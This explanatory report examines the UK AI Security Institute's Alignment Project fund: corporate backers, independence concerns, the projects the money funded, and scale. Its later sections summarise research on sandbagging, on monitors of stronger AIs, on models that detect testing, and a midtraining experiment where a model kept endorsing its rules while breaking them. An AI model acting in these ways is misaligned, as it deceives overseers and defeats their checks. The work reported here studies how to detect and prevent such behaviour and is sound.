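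This also suggests a more convincing version of the ministers' argument. Research may do little to win over people who dislike AI because they worry about fraud or their jobs, but it could help prevent the sort of public failure that makes existing users give up. DSIT's interviews offer some support for this, since media reports alone had put off a few firms. The benefit would be hard to measure because prevented failures can't be counted.

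### Whether the framing plays down the danger

One objection to the ministers' emphasis on trust is that it makes a possible threat sound like a marketing problem. If the aim is to raise trust, a campaign of reassurance might do so more cheaply than research, but greater trust in systems that don't warrant it would expose more people to harm. Honest research can also lower trust, by showing that a popular system is less controllable than its users think. A minister who had promised greater confidence would have reason to find that result unwelcome, although it might be the most valuable thing the fund produced.

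Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards diffusion, adoption and development. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India disputes the wider story that the summit left safety and frontier risks behind. On either account, a British minister seeking attention in New Delhi had good reason to talk about what AI could do for hospitals and jobs.

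Defenders of the framing can reply that it wins support for the same research. A finance ministry or a growth-minded colleague who dismisses warnings about uncontrollable AI may still pay for reliable AI, and the scientists do the same work whichever argument secured the budget. The first round supports this reply. The AI Security Institute had chosen its 60 projects by the time ministers made their speeches, and its criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, not public trust. The ministers' softer language left out the danger of rogue AI, but Quinn still put it in the headline of *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*.

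There is no evidence, however, that the adoption argument brought in any of the new backers, and it could later weaken the case for alignment research. Firms' use of AI was rising quickly before the funded research could have had much effect. An official who took Narayan's reasoning literally might conclude from those figures that AI was spreading well enough without alignment research. Rising adoption does not weaken the argument that the research is needed because AI is dangerous. By November 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling directly for humans to keep control of AI.

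## The companies' case, and the objection that their money compromises independence

The ministers made an argument about trust, but OpenAI argues in its statement on the grant that alignment needs research from people outside companies like itself. OpenAI does not mention public confidence or adoption there. It is also helping to pay these outside researchers, which raises a question about their independence.

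### Why a company would pay outsiders

OpenAI divides alignment research by what the work requires. Some experiments need access to frontier models and a great deal of computing power, which the companies have and most universities don't. OpenAI treats these as its own job, along with methods meant to keep working as models become more capable. Researchers can make considerable progress on other questions without these resources, for example by proving mathematically what a weak checker can verify about a stronger system's answers. OpenAI wrote that the laboratories have no comparative advantage in "many kinds of useful inquiry", and the fields it named in describing the fund include computational complexity, cryptography, game theory and cognitive science.

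The claim is more modest than it looks because it uses "comparative advantage" in the economic sense. A company could be better than a university at theory and still benefit from leaving theory to others, if its researchers' time is worth more on experiments that only it can run.

OpenAI also presented outside research as insurance. Breakthroughs on the way to more general AI might change the alignment problem, and today's main methods might stop working as models grow. Teams that all rely on the same assumption, such as that people training a model can tell good answers from bad ones, will all fail at once if it is wrong. OpenAI therefore wanted "uncorrelated" work, including ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans.

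Mia Glaese of OpenAI made the same point in the UK government release, arguing that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". She described the grant as a complement to OpenAI's internal work. Microsoft offered no comparable argument, so the companies' public case for the February pledges comes from OpenAI.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, reached a similar conclusion for reasons less flattering to the companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, written shortly before leaving the institute, Irving recalls leaving DeepMind believing that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside an AI developer, because of its scale and access to models. Irving now calls that "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or anything that needs complete access to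 a leading model's inner workings. The mistake was to treat this work as the important part of safety research. Irving thinks company safety teams keep to a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because they do what their employer is best placed to do and partly because of culture and "groupthink", and that these strategies may well not be enough.

AISI's work on control gives the argument some support. According to Irving, no developer had control measures when the institute began studying them, so one group of researchers had to simulate a defence while another attacked it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this general kind. Outsiders were evidently working on the problem before the companies deployed these monitors, though Irving doesn't claim that AISI's research led to them. Irving also has a stake in the argument, having announced plans for a non-profit for alignment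 research, the sort of organisation such grants support.

How much outsiders' independence matters depends on the reasons for paying them. A little steering by a company would do limited harm if outsiders are useful mainly for work the company has no special talent for. But Irving believes the problem is the companies' shared habits of thought, in which case steering would remove most of the benefit of funding outsiders. The same follows from OpenAI's insurance argument.

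### The objection

AISI tests, or has agreed to test, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are among the backers of its fund. The worry is that an institute with a company's money in its fund may be slower to publish a damaging result about that company's product, or gentler in describing it. Officials who hope for another grant could do this without being asked.

The institute also has little to bargain with. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has no regulatory power and that developers don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models. The institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. There can be good reasons for this, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but outsiders often can't check whether a finding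 was softened. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", which implies that either company could end them.

In January 2025, six months before the fund opened, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* described the institute's researchers as free from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. That is still true of their employment, but it no longer fully describes the institute's position, because OpenAI and Microsoft now back the fund.

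Another version of the objection concerns digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, welcomed the project but argued that safety also depends on where data is kept and who owns the infrastructure. Boost warned against relying too heavily on foreign technology giants with "undue influence" over how Britain governs its data. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft for cloud customers, so Boost has a commercial interest in the argument.

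Boost's point applies only partly to the fund. A grant to a mathematician gives OpenAI no control over British data, and a single payment creates less dependence than a cloud contract that a hospital can't easily leave. Donated computing is closer to what Boost had in mind, because researchers who accept a company's credits run their experiments on its machines and may build their methods around its tools. The programme could also become dependent on the money. If ministers come to count on sums as large as OpenAI's, a company can shrink the programme by not giving again. The two new corporate backers are also not entirely separate, since Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

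The government may also be a customer. A government that wants to use a company's model and also accepts the company's money for research has more than one reason to hope that the model does well in tests. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, the AI Now Institute pointed to a series of announcements that major AI companies would put their models to national security uses, and warned that weaknesses in those models could threaten national security. AI Now's statement predates the fund and makes no allegation about donors.

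### How industry money affects research elsewhere

Sponsors can affect both the answers researchers reach and the questions they ask. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes a well-established "funding effect", a statistical link between industry sponsorship and conclusions that favour the sponsor, regardless of the quality of the methods. It distinguishes this effect from shifts in research agendas, which can happen without any biased results. *The Science for Profit Model* explains that a company can fund sound research whose focus guarantees an outcome that is safe for the industry.

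Food research provides a clear example. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40% concerned physical inactivity as a health risk and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if every project was well conducted, the public would have learned more from them about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

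In medicine, *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* describes a review of 36 studies on sponsorship and research agendas. Seven used internal industry records, which revealed tactics for reshaping whole areas of research around topics that suited the industry's legal and policy positions. Studies of links between universities and industry are less consistent. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some found a skew towards private needs and others found no significant skew. It also criticises the methods on both sides, because scientists in surveys and interviews may overlook outside influences on their own choices.

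Social media research is a closer comparison, since academics there also depend on a few technology companies for access. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in leading journals and searched public records for their authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. About half of the articles (49%) had at least one author with a tie through funding, collaboration or employment, but a reader could have found such a tie in only 20% of them. Articles with ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove funding caused this pattern. It could also arise without any pressure if companies choose to work with scientists who already study users instead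 of platforms.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than expected and drew more on recent work. These findings suggest that company money goes to influential research or helps to make research influential, but they don't show that the money changed any conclusions. Still, favouring recent work and other industry-funded papers is close to the narrowness that Irving describes.

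The comparison with alignment has limits. A food company loses if scientists show that its product makes people ill, whereas an AI company that wants to sell agents to banks gains if someone works out how to make agents reliable. On many questions, its interests and the public's are the same. They differ over findings that would delay the company or reduce its sales, such as evidence that an entire training method can't be made safe, or that developers should delay a certain kind of system. A company could discourage such work without suppressing it, just by showing more enthusiasm for technical fixes.

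### Influence over single grants

OpenAI's main answer is that its grant does not influence which projects are selected, and the timetable partly supports this. Under the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent a short proposal. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, scored the proposals and then spent about four weeks helping shortlisted applicants write full versions. A separate panel assessed these, and the sponsors could not sit on it because they might have favoured projects they had helped to shape. A selection board then made the funding decisions. AISI had planned to finish the whole process in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant.

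However, these rules have a gap, because the guidance also allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirmed that certain funders might apply additional scoring, but did not name them or explain how much their scores would count. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers when the institute published this rule. Neither document shows that a company scored applications by its own criteria.

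The rule matters for OpenAI because the company said its money would increase the number of vetted projects the fund could support. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so somebody had to decide which projects the extra money would pay for. If AISI ranked the proposals and used the money to go further down its list, OpenAI had no say in which projects it funded. If backers could pick from the vetted pool, OpenAI could have favoured some projects without interfering with the expert reviews. OpenAI says it did not influence the process, which suggests that AISI used a ranked list, but this is the donor's own account, and AISI has not published the order in which it chose projects.

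Renaissance Philanthropy's role is a weaker safeguard than it may sound. A non-profit that administers a grant can make it harder for the company to pressure researchers privately, by putting some distance between them. But OpenAI said only that Renaissance Philanthropy would support "the grant's administration", which could range from processing invoices to overseeing contracts and doesn't necessarily include deciding who gets the money.

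Funders can also affect a project after selection. The fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and that they should clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results. These may be routine precautions, since AISI mentioned commercially sensitive information mainly in connection with venture capital. But the publication terms probably matter more than the selection process to a researcher with an unwelcome finding. Although researchers keep the intellectual property they create, the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. It is unclear whether this includes the companies that back it.

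### Influence over the agenda

AISI set the fund's priorities in 2025, before OpenAI joined. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, which suggests that the fund was not designed around a donor's existing interests. The rules also allowed research that could be awkward for the backers, since AISI accepted policy studies and other non-technical proposals, as well as projects on new threats, if they fitted its priorities.

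But companies' ideas had other ways to reach the agenda. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that it had described some topics in more detail because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them. One example was scalable oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, including debates between AI systems. The institute also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. AISI's senior staff would have brought ideas from OpenAI and DeepMind to the fund even if neither company had given money.

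A donation is more likely to affect a later agenda, where officials might leave out a topic that could put a donor off. This would be hard to detect from any single decision. Researchers could look for it by comparing the subjects of projects with and without company money, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did, but they would need to know which backer had paid for which project.

### Influence over testing

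The grant gives OpenAI little direct influence over AISI's testers, because it funds outside research and equals only about 8% of the institute's yearly funding.

Control over access to models gives the companies much more leverage than their money does. The UK government page for the fund advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective AISI staff, and a developer that disliked a test result could delay or restrict that access without changing its grant. This conflict would remain even if AISI returned all the companies' money. A legal right to test models before release would do more to remove it than any change to the fund.

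AISI has published unflattering findings since the pledges, including its report on the July 2026 incident. But one frank report cannot show how the institute treats the results it keeps private.

### Advisers with more than one role

OpenAI (2024) announced Zico Kolter's appointment to its board on 8 August 2024, almost a year before the Alignment Project opened. Kolter now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Kolter also chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that the committee can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Chairing the committee is closer to the fund's aims than an ordinary directorship because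 the job is to restrain the company, but Kolter still helps to govern one of the fund's backers.

Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first 60 grants. The AI Security Institute named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant, but the government's release the same day described Bengio and Kolter only by their academic positions and did not mention either connection. Both advisers also have ties to another backer, Schmidt Sciences, which described Kolter as a grantee and said it had supported Bengio's safety research (Schmidt Sciences, 2025).

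How much these overlaps matter depends on what the advisers do. The government's release says that the advisory board leads the project, while the project's website says only that it guides "the direction and research focus". According to the application documents, the assessment panel and the selection board make the funding decisions, and the advisers have no part in them. If the process worked that way, Bengio had no vote on LawZero's grant and Kolter had none on how the fund spent OpenAI's money. There is no evidence that either acted improperly.

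AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but did not explain how. The rule covers the assessment of applications, not the advisory board. The OpenAI Foundation was more specific when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee in September 2026. Christiano also advises the American government's AI testing body, and the foundation noted in its announcement that he would recuse himself there from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". AISI could publish an equally short statement for each of its advisers. According to The Star, AISI's co-founder Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, has previously sold holdings to avoid a conflict of interest.

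### Disclosures that would settle the matter

For individual grants, the most useful evidence would be AISI's ranking of the shortlisted proposals before and after OpenAI's money arrived, with the unsuccessful applicants' names removed. If the extra grants went to the next projects on the list, OpenAI's assurance would be correct. AISI could also publish any scores that backers gave and the date its talks with OpenAI began, since a company negotiating in the autumn could have known about the proposals while reviewers were still assessing them.

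The grant agreements would show whether any backer can approve projects, delay publication or receive results early. Microsoft's would be especially informative because the company has disclosed so little about its pledge. For the advisers, a register of interests and a record of who withdrew from which discussions would be enough.

The terms on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft give AISI access to their models would show whether a company can limit what the institute tests or publishes. AISI could also state whether the staff who seek money from companies have any say over how it reports on those companies' models. Some of the access terms may have to stay confidential for security reasons, but a parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, could read them in private and report on whether the safeguards work.

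## What the added money paid for

AISI hasn't published its ranking of the proposals, so nobody outside the fund can name the projects that OpenAI's or Microsoft's money paid for. But we can estimate from the published figures how many extra projects the February pledges supported. The funded researchers have also begun to publish their work.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers had six weeks to apply, until 10 September 2025. In its application guidance, the UK AI Security Institute asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and 200 on the budget. It received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its announcement of the grants.

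Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged each proposal on five criteria and told applicants they had to meet all of them. A proposal had to be relevant to the fund's aims, have a feasible plan for the time and money requested, and be innovative, meaning that it went beyond small improvements to existing methods. It also had to be actionable, which meant producing something tangible and explaining how others would use it. Finally, the team had to be able to do the work. AISI had no preference between theory and experiments, or between quick results and long-term ones.

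About one in eight proposals, 101 in all, reached the second stage. AISI had allowed a week for this first round of screening, in a timetable set before it knew how many people would apply. Shortlisted applicants then had until 15 October to write a full proposal with help from AISI staff, before the expert review and the selection board's decision.

Sixty projects won grants, and the UK government says they span eight countries. About 7.5% of applicants were successful, compared with 59% of shortlisted teams. The size of the fund mattered most at the last stage, when AISI had to choose among shortlisted proposals it already liked.

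### The shortfall in late 2025

AISI had found more good proposals than it could fund. On 27 November 2025, eight days after it had planned to finish notifying applicants, its chief scientist appealed for donors on the social network Bluesky. Irving (2025) wrote that about 100 applications were "very promising" and that this left the fund £13 million to £17 million short.

Adding that gap to the original £15 million implies that AISI wanted to spend £28 million to £32 million. Spread over 100 projects, this would be about £300,000 each, well below the £450,000 average of the 60 grants. Irving may have expected some of the 100 to fail the final review. At £450,000 each, the money would have paid for 62 to 71 projects, close to the 60 that AISI funded. In that case, the £12 million announced in February nearly closed the gap, falling £1 million short of the lowest estimate of its size. If Irving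 hoped to fund all 100, about 40 promising projects still went unfunded.

AISI had said publicly that it was short of money for projects it had already rated highly. This is good evidence that the February pledges paid for research the fund could not otherwise have supported. OpenAI announced its grant 12 weeks after the appeal, but it is unclear whether the appeal influenced its decision.

### How many projects the new money added

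Additionality means the research that happened only because of a given contribution. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the £27 million total by 60 grants, which gives an average of £450,000 per grant. At that average, the £12 million of new money paid for about 27 grants, including about 12 from OpenAI's £5.6 million. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33.

This assumes that the whole £27 million went to these projects and that the total is all cash, excluding Amazon's cloud credits, worth up to £5 million. The UK government's home page for the fund supports the first assumption, as it lists first-round awards of over £27 million for "over 60 projects".

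The credits were probably on top of the total, since the launch release listed them separately from the grants. AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to research proposals, and in a separate answer mentioned "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". But it never explicitly excluded the credits from the total, and it said support packages could mix cash and credits. The table shows the estimate with and without the credits, as well as a cautious case in which every extra project received £1 million, the usual maximum.

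| Assumption | Cash per extra grant | Grants from the £12 million | Grants from OpenAI's £5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £27 million is all cash | £450,000 | 27 | 12 |
| The £27 million includes £5 million of credits | £367,000 | 33 | 15 |
| Every extra grant was £1 million | £1,000,000 | 12 | 5 or 6 |

Some grants were far below the average. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers would each receive computing resources and $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for a second. If these are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth roughly £90,000. The money came through CIFAR, a backer since the launch, which funded four Canadian projects. If all four received the same amount, the other 56 grants averaged about £475,000, and the new money would pay for 25 grants of that size, instead of 27 at the overall average.

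It is harder to know what would have happened without the pledges. AISI might have trimmed each grant to fund more than 33 projects, or found another donor. Some of the researchers might also have done the work anyway. Eva Silverstein of Stanford, for example, won a grant to improve how developers train AI models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), on a technique central to that project, came out in January, the month before AISI announced the grants. It credits Silverstein's funding to the Simons Foundation's programmes. LawZero had also published the design behind its project in 2025. About 27 grants is therefore a fair estimate of what the new money paid for, but some of that research would probably have happened without it.

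New money can also make projects longer. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six months to two years for the fund's projects in general. It did not keep strictly to the shorter range. On 10 February, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced a two-year grant from DSIT, then AISI's parent department. This was nine days before OpenAI's announcement, so at least one team knew it had funding before the new backers were made public.

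### Scientist AI

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is designing an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Developers train chatbots to imitate human text, then reward them for answers people like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both steps can produce goals nobody intended. A model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for pleasing answers may teach it to influence its users.

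LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, starts by labelling its training data by source. If an author claims on a web page that a drug is safe, the system records that the author made this claim on a certain date. It treats only direct measurements, calculations and proofs as established facts. The system then treats a threat or a lie in the data as something to explain rather than copy.

One component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might help answer a question, and another, the Predictor, estimates how likely they are. Given an unproved mathematical statement, the Explainer might outline a proof. The Predictor would judge whether the outline works and how much it raises the chance that the statement is true. The hypotheses are in ordinary language, so a person can read the reasoning along with the answer.

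Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm would be if the system released the answer rather than withholding it. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. The same check can apply to actions an AI agent proposes, such as the delete command at PocketOS.

The Predictor's training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway, meaning one that would raise the risk of harm above an acceptable level even behind the guardrail:

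chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All the Predictors that training could start from are grouped by how closely they match the training target, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C should be modest because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both claims are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure R or C for a real system. It also states what source labelling must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. The guarantee doesn't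 cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and people could still build the Predictor into a harmful agent.

### Incentives and memory

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study mechanism design, which is about writing rules that lead people with private information to act as the rule-maker wants. In a well-designed auction, for instance, bidders reveal what a painting is worth to them even though the seller can't check. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the same approach to AI systems whose goals and abilities their users don't know. They thank the Alignment Project for financial support.

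One of their examples is about sandbagging, where an AI system does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The best action depends on the circumstances, represented by a number θ. The human wants the AI's action, a, to equal θ and suffers a loss of (a − θ)² when it doesn't. The AI prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The human tests the AI before deciding which actions to allow. The AI can hide abilities during the test but can't fake ones it lacks.

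The outcome depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the human can safely give more freedom to those that do well on the test, so they have no reason to hide their abilities. The human then does as well as someone who knew everything about the AI from the start. If they are more biased, the human would want to restrict the best performers, which gives them a reason to do badly. Testing is then useless for setting permissions, and the human does best by allowing every system the same actions. The second case is uncomfortable for AI companies, which commonly use tests to decide how freely to deploy a model.

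Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak AI that monitors a stronger one. They show that a human can write a menu of reward schemes so that even a biased monitor picks the one that makes the stronger AI do exactly what the human wants. The human doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, but the monitor must see the stronger AI's bias. It might do this by reading the stronger AI's reasoning, which could fail if that reasoning is misleading. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting "certainly oversimplified" and hope it will lead to experiments.

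The grant also covers what AISI calls "memory design". An operator can choose what an AI system remembers, whereas people can't forget on command. Erasing a system's memory of earlier tests, for example, might make it harder for the system to learn what a test looks like. Erasing too much would make it less useful, so the researchers have a trade-off to study. The five examples in the September paper don't include memory.

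### A training method with predictable outcomes

Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training so that it makes fewer errors. Many settings of those numbers can do equally well on the training examples, and developers can't predict which one an optimiser will reach. The setting it reaches could determine whether the model is always honest or honest only when someone seems to be checking.

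Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. An ordinary optimiser works like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which stops in whatever hollow it reaches. In their method the ball never loses energy, so it keeps moving, and the laws of its motion determine how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. Researchers would therefore know in advance how likely different outcomes were and could try to change those probabilities.

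The project will test the method on larger models. It will also test whether training speeds up with a change to attention, the part of a modern language model that relates the words in a text to one another. The most important question for alignment is whether researchers can use the method to steer training towards an aligned model when a misaligned one would be simpler. Besides the probabilities, they will need a way to tell which parts of the landscape contain aligned models, because a formula based on training error can't distinguish an honest model from one that merely does well in training.

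### Other projects and an early result

AISI lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields the fund covers. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the more theoretical grants. Benjamin Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a team with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari that is studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. In economics, Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak won a grant for work on misalignment and trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

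Other projects are closer to problems that developers already face. At Amii, Linglong Kong is testing a statistical way to correct models that learn to cheat or drift from their purpose, and Bei Jiang is adapting methods from other fields to estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. At the ELLIS Institute, the grant pays for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested would undermine much of AISI's own work.

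The most substantial experimental result so far comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the Alignment Project funded jointly with the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. In alignment midtraining, developers give a partly trained model many documents about how it should behave before they train it on specific examples. They hope the model will absorb general principles and apply them in situations the examples don't cover.

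Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented shipping business, in which a model chose one of five ships for each voyage. In midtraining, they trained some models on documents about following a charter of rules and others on documents about maximising profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. In cases where the two approaches conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, so midtraining had worked.

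The researchers then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it still stated the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who checked it by asking about its principles would have found nothing wrong.

Midtraining also did little to make models follow rules that the later examples left out. In another test, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model obeyed the other two 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents, and a smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not yet show that midtraining can solve the central problems of aligning powerful AI. Their setting was artificial, and they acknowledge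 that the leading companies may use better methods. Still, the result is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the technique, and it does not particularly favour the developers among the fund's backers.

### How directly the work bears on human control

Control depends partly on noticing that a system is going wrong. The work at the ELLIS Institute, Jiang's project and the midtraining experiments are all relevant to this. Baines and colleagues have already shown one way a routine check can miss a change in behaviour.

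Fewer of these projects would help anyone stop a system. LawZero's guardrail is the clearest case, because it would block a dangerous action whatever the reason for it. Bergemann and Morris's results on permissions could help an operator decide how much freedom to give an agent. Both were still theoretical in the researchers' 2026 papers. The Stanford projects are less directly relevant, since a better theory of training or preferences might make misaligned systems less likely but would not help anyone who already had one.

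This balance is consistent with the fund's rules. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* allowed applicants to choose between stopping dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them. The projects described here are only about a sixth of the 60, and others may deal with control more directly.

It is too early to judge most of the portfolio by its results. The ELLIS Institute's grant runs for two years, and several of the theoretical projects would need experiments on large models before developers could use their results. AISI can't require companies to adopt the findings, so even a successful method will improve human control only if developers choose to use it.

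## Whether the fund was large enough and whether it lasted

The Alignment Project was large for independent alignment research but very small next to the AI industry. OpenAI was comparing it with other research funds when it called the project one of the largest of its kind. Quinn compared it with the industry, calling £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into faster AI development, and asked how seriously the companies and the government were taking the effort. Both judgements depend on the date, because spending on alignment and on AI in general grew quickly after the fund opened.

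### Other money for alignment research

When the fund launched in July 2025, its supporters had a good case for its size. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic donor in the field, funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to an analysis by Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project started with £15 million, or about $20 million. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the first covers a single year's grants and the second was for projects lasting up to two years, but the new fund was still a substantial addition to a small field.

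"One of the largest" is a safer description of the Alignment Project than "the largest". ARIA, one of the fund's backers, announced a larger British programme of the same general kind in 2024, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. People may disagree about how much of that programme counts as alignment research.

By the time OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the fund stood out less. In January 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it had raised over $30 million the previous year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, so one organisation had raised more than four-fifths as much in a year as the whole coalition had gathered for 60 projects. Some of FAR.AI's money was for building up the field rather than for research. Its main supporters included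 Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a far larger grant, committing $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that Geoffrey Irving and other former AISI staff had helped to found the month before. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. The base alone is three times the size of the Alignment Project and nine times what Open Philanthropy spent on this kind of work in 2024. Resolution didn't announce how many years the money should last,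 so we can't calculate an annual figure.

### What the companies spend

Quinn's "trillions" are real but make a poor comparison, because much of that money will pay for running AI products for customers, and any research budget looks trivial next to it. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on computing, data centres and power for AI will reach about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031.

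The research spending of a single company is a fairer comparison. According to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World, linked from Buntz's article, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than the ongoing research spending of drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly. That is about $54 million a day, so Anthropic, one of the fund's backers, spent the equivalent of the entire Alignment Project about every 16 hours.

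| Money | Date | Amount | Multiple of the fund's £27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight | 2024 | about $12 million | 0.3 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Announced in 2024 | £59 million | 2.2 |
| The Alignment Project at its launch | July 2025 | £15 million | 0.6 |
| Funding commitments to FAR.AI | 2025 | over $30 million | 0.8 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, base only | July 2026 | $108 million | 3 |
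| The same grant with the conditional part | July 2026 | $160 million | 4.4 |
| Anthropic's research and development | January to June 2026 | $9.74 billion | about 270 |

Anthropic's figure includes safety research, which the chart doesn't separate out, so it overstates what the company spends on making AI more capable. This hardly affects the comparison, because even if only a tenth of the money had gone on capabilities, the company would still have spent about 27 times the size of the fund on them in six months.

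The gap was also widening. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, and the operating total also includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, so neither measures research spending alone. But they suggest that the figure for the first half of the year already understates what Anthropic spends on research.

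### Enough for what?

A fund for outside researchers can be useful with a smaller budget than a company's. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but a mathematician working on a proof mostly needs a salary. The fund supported a lot of theoretical work, so its money paid for more research than a comparison with company budgets suggests.

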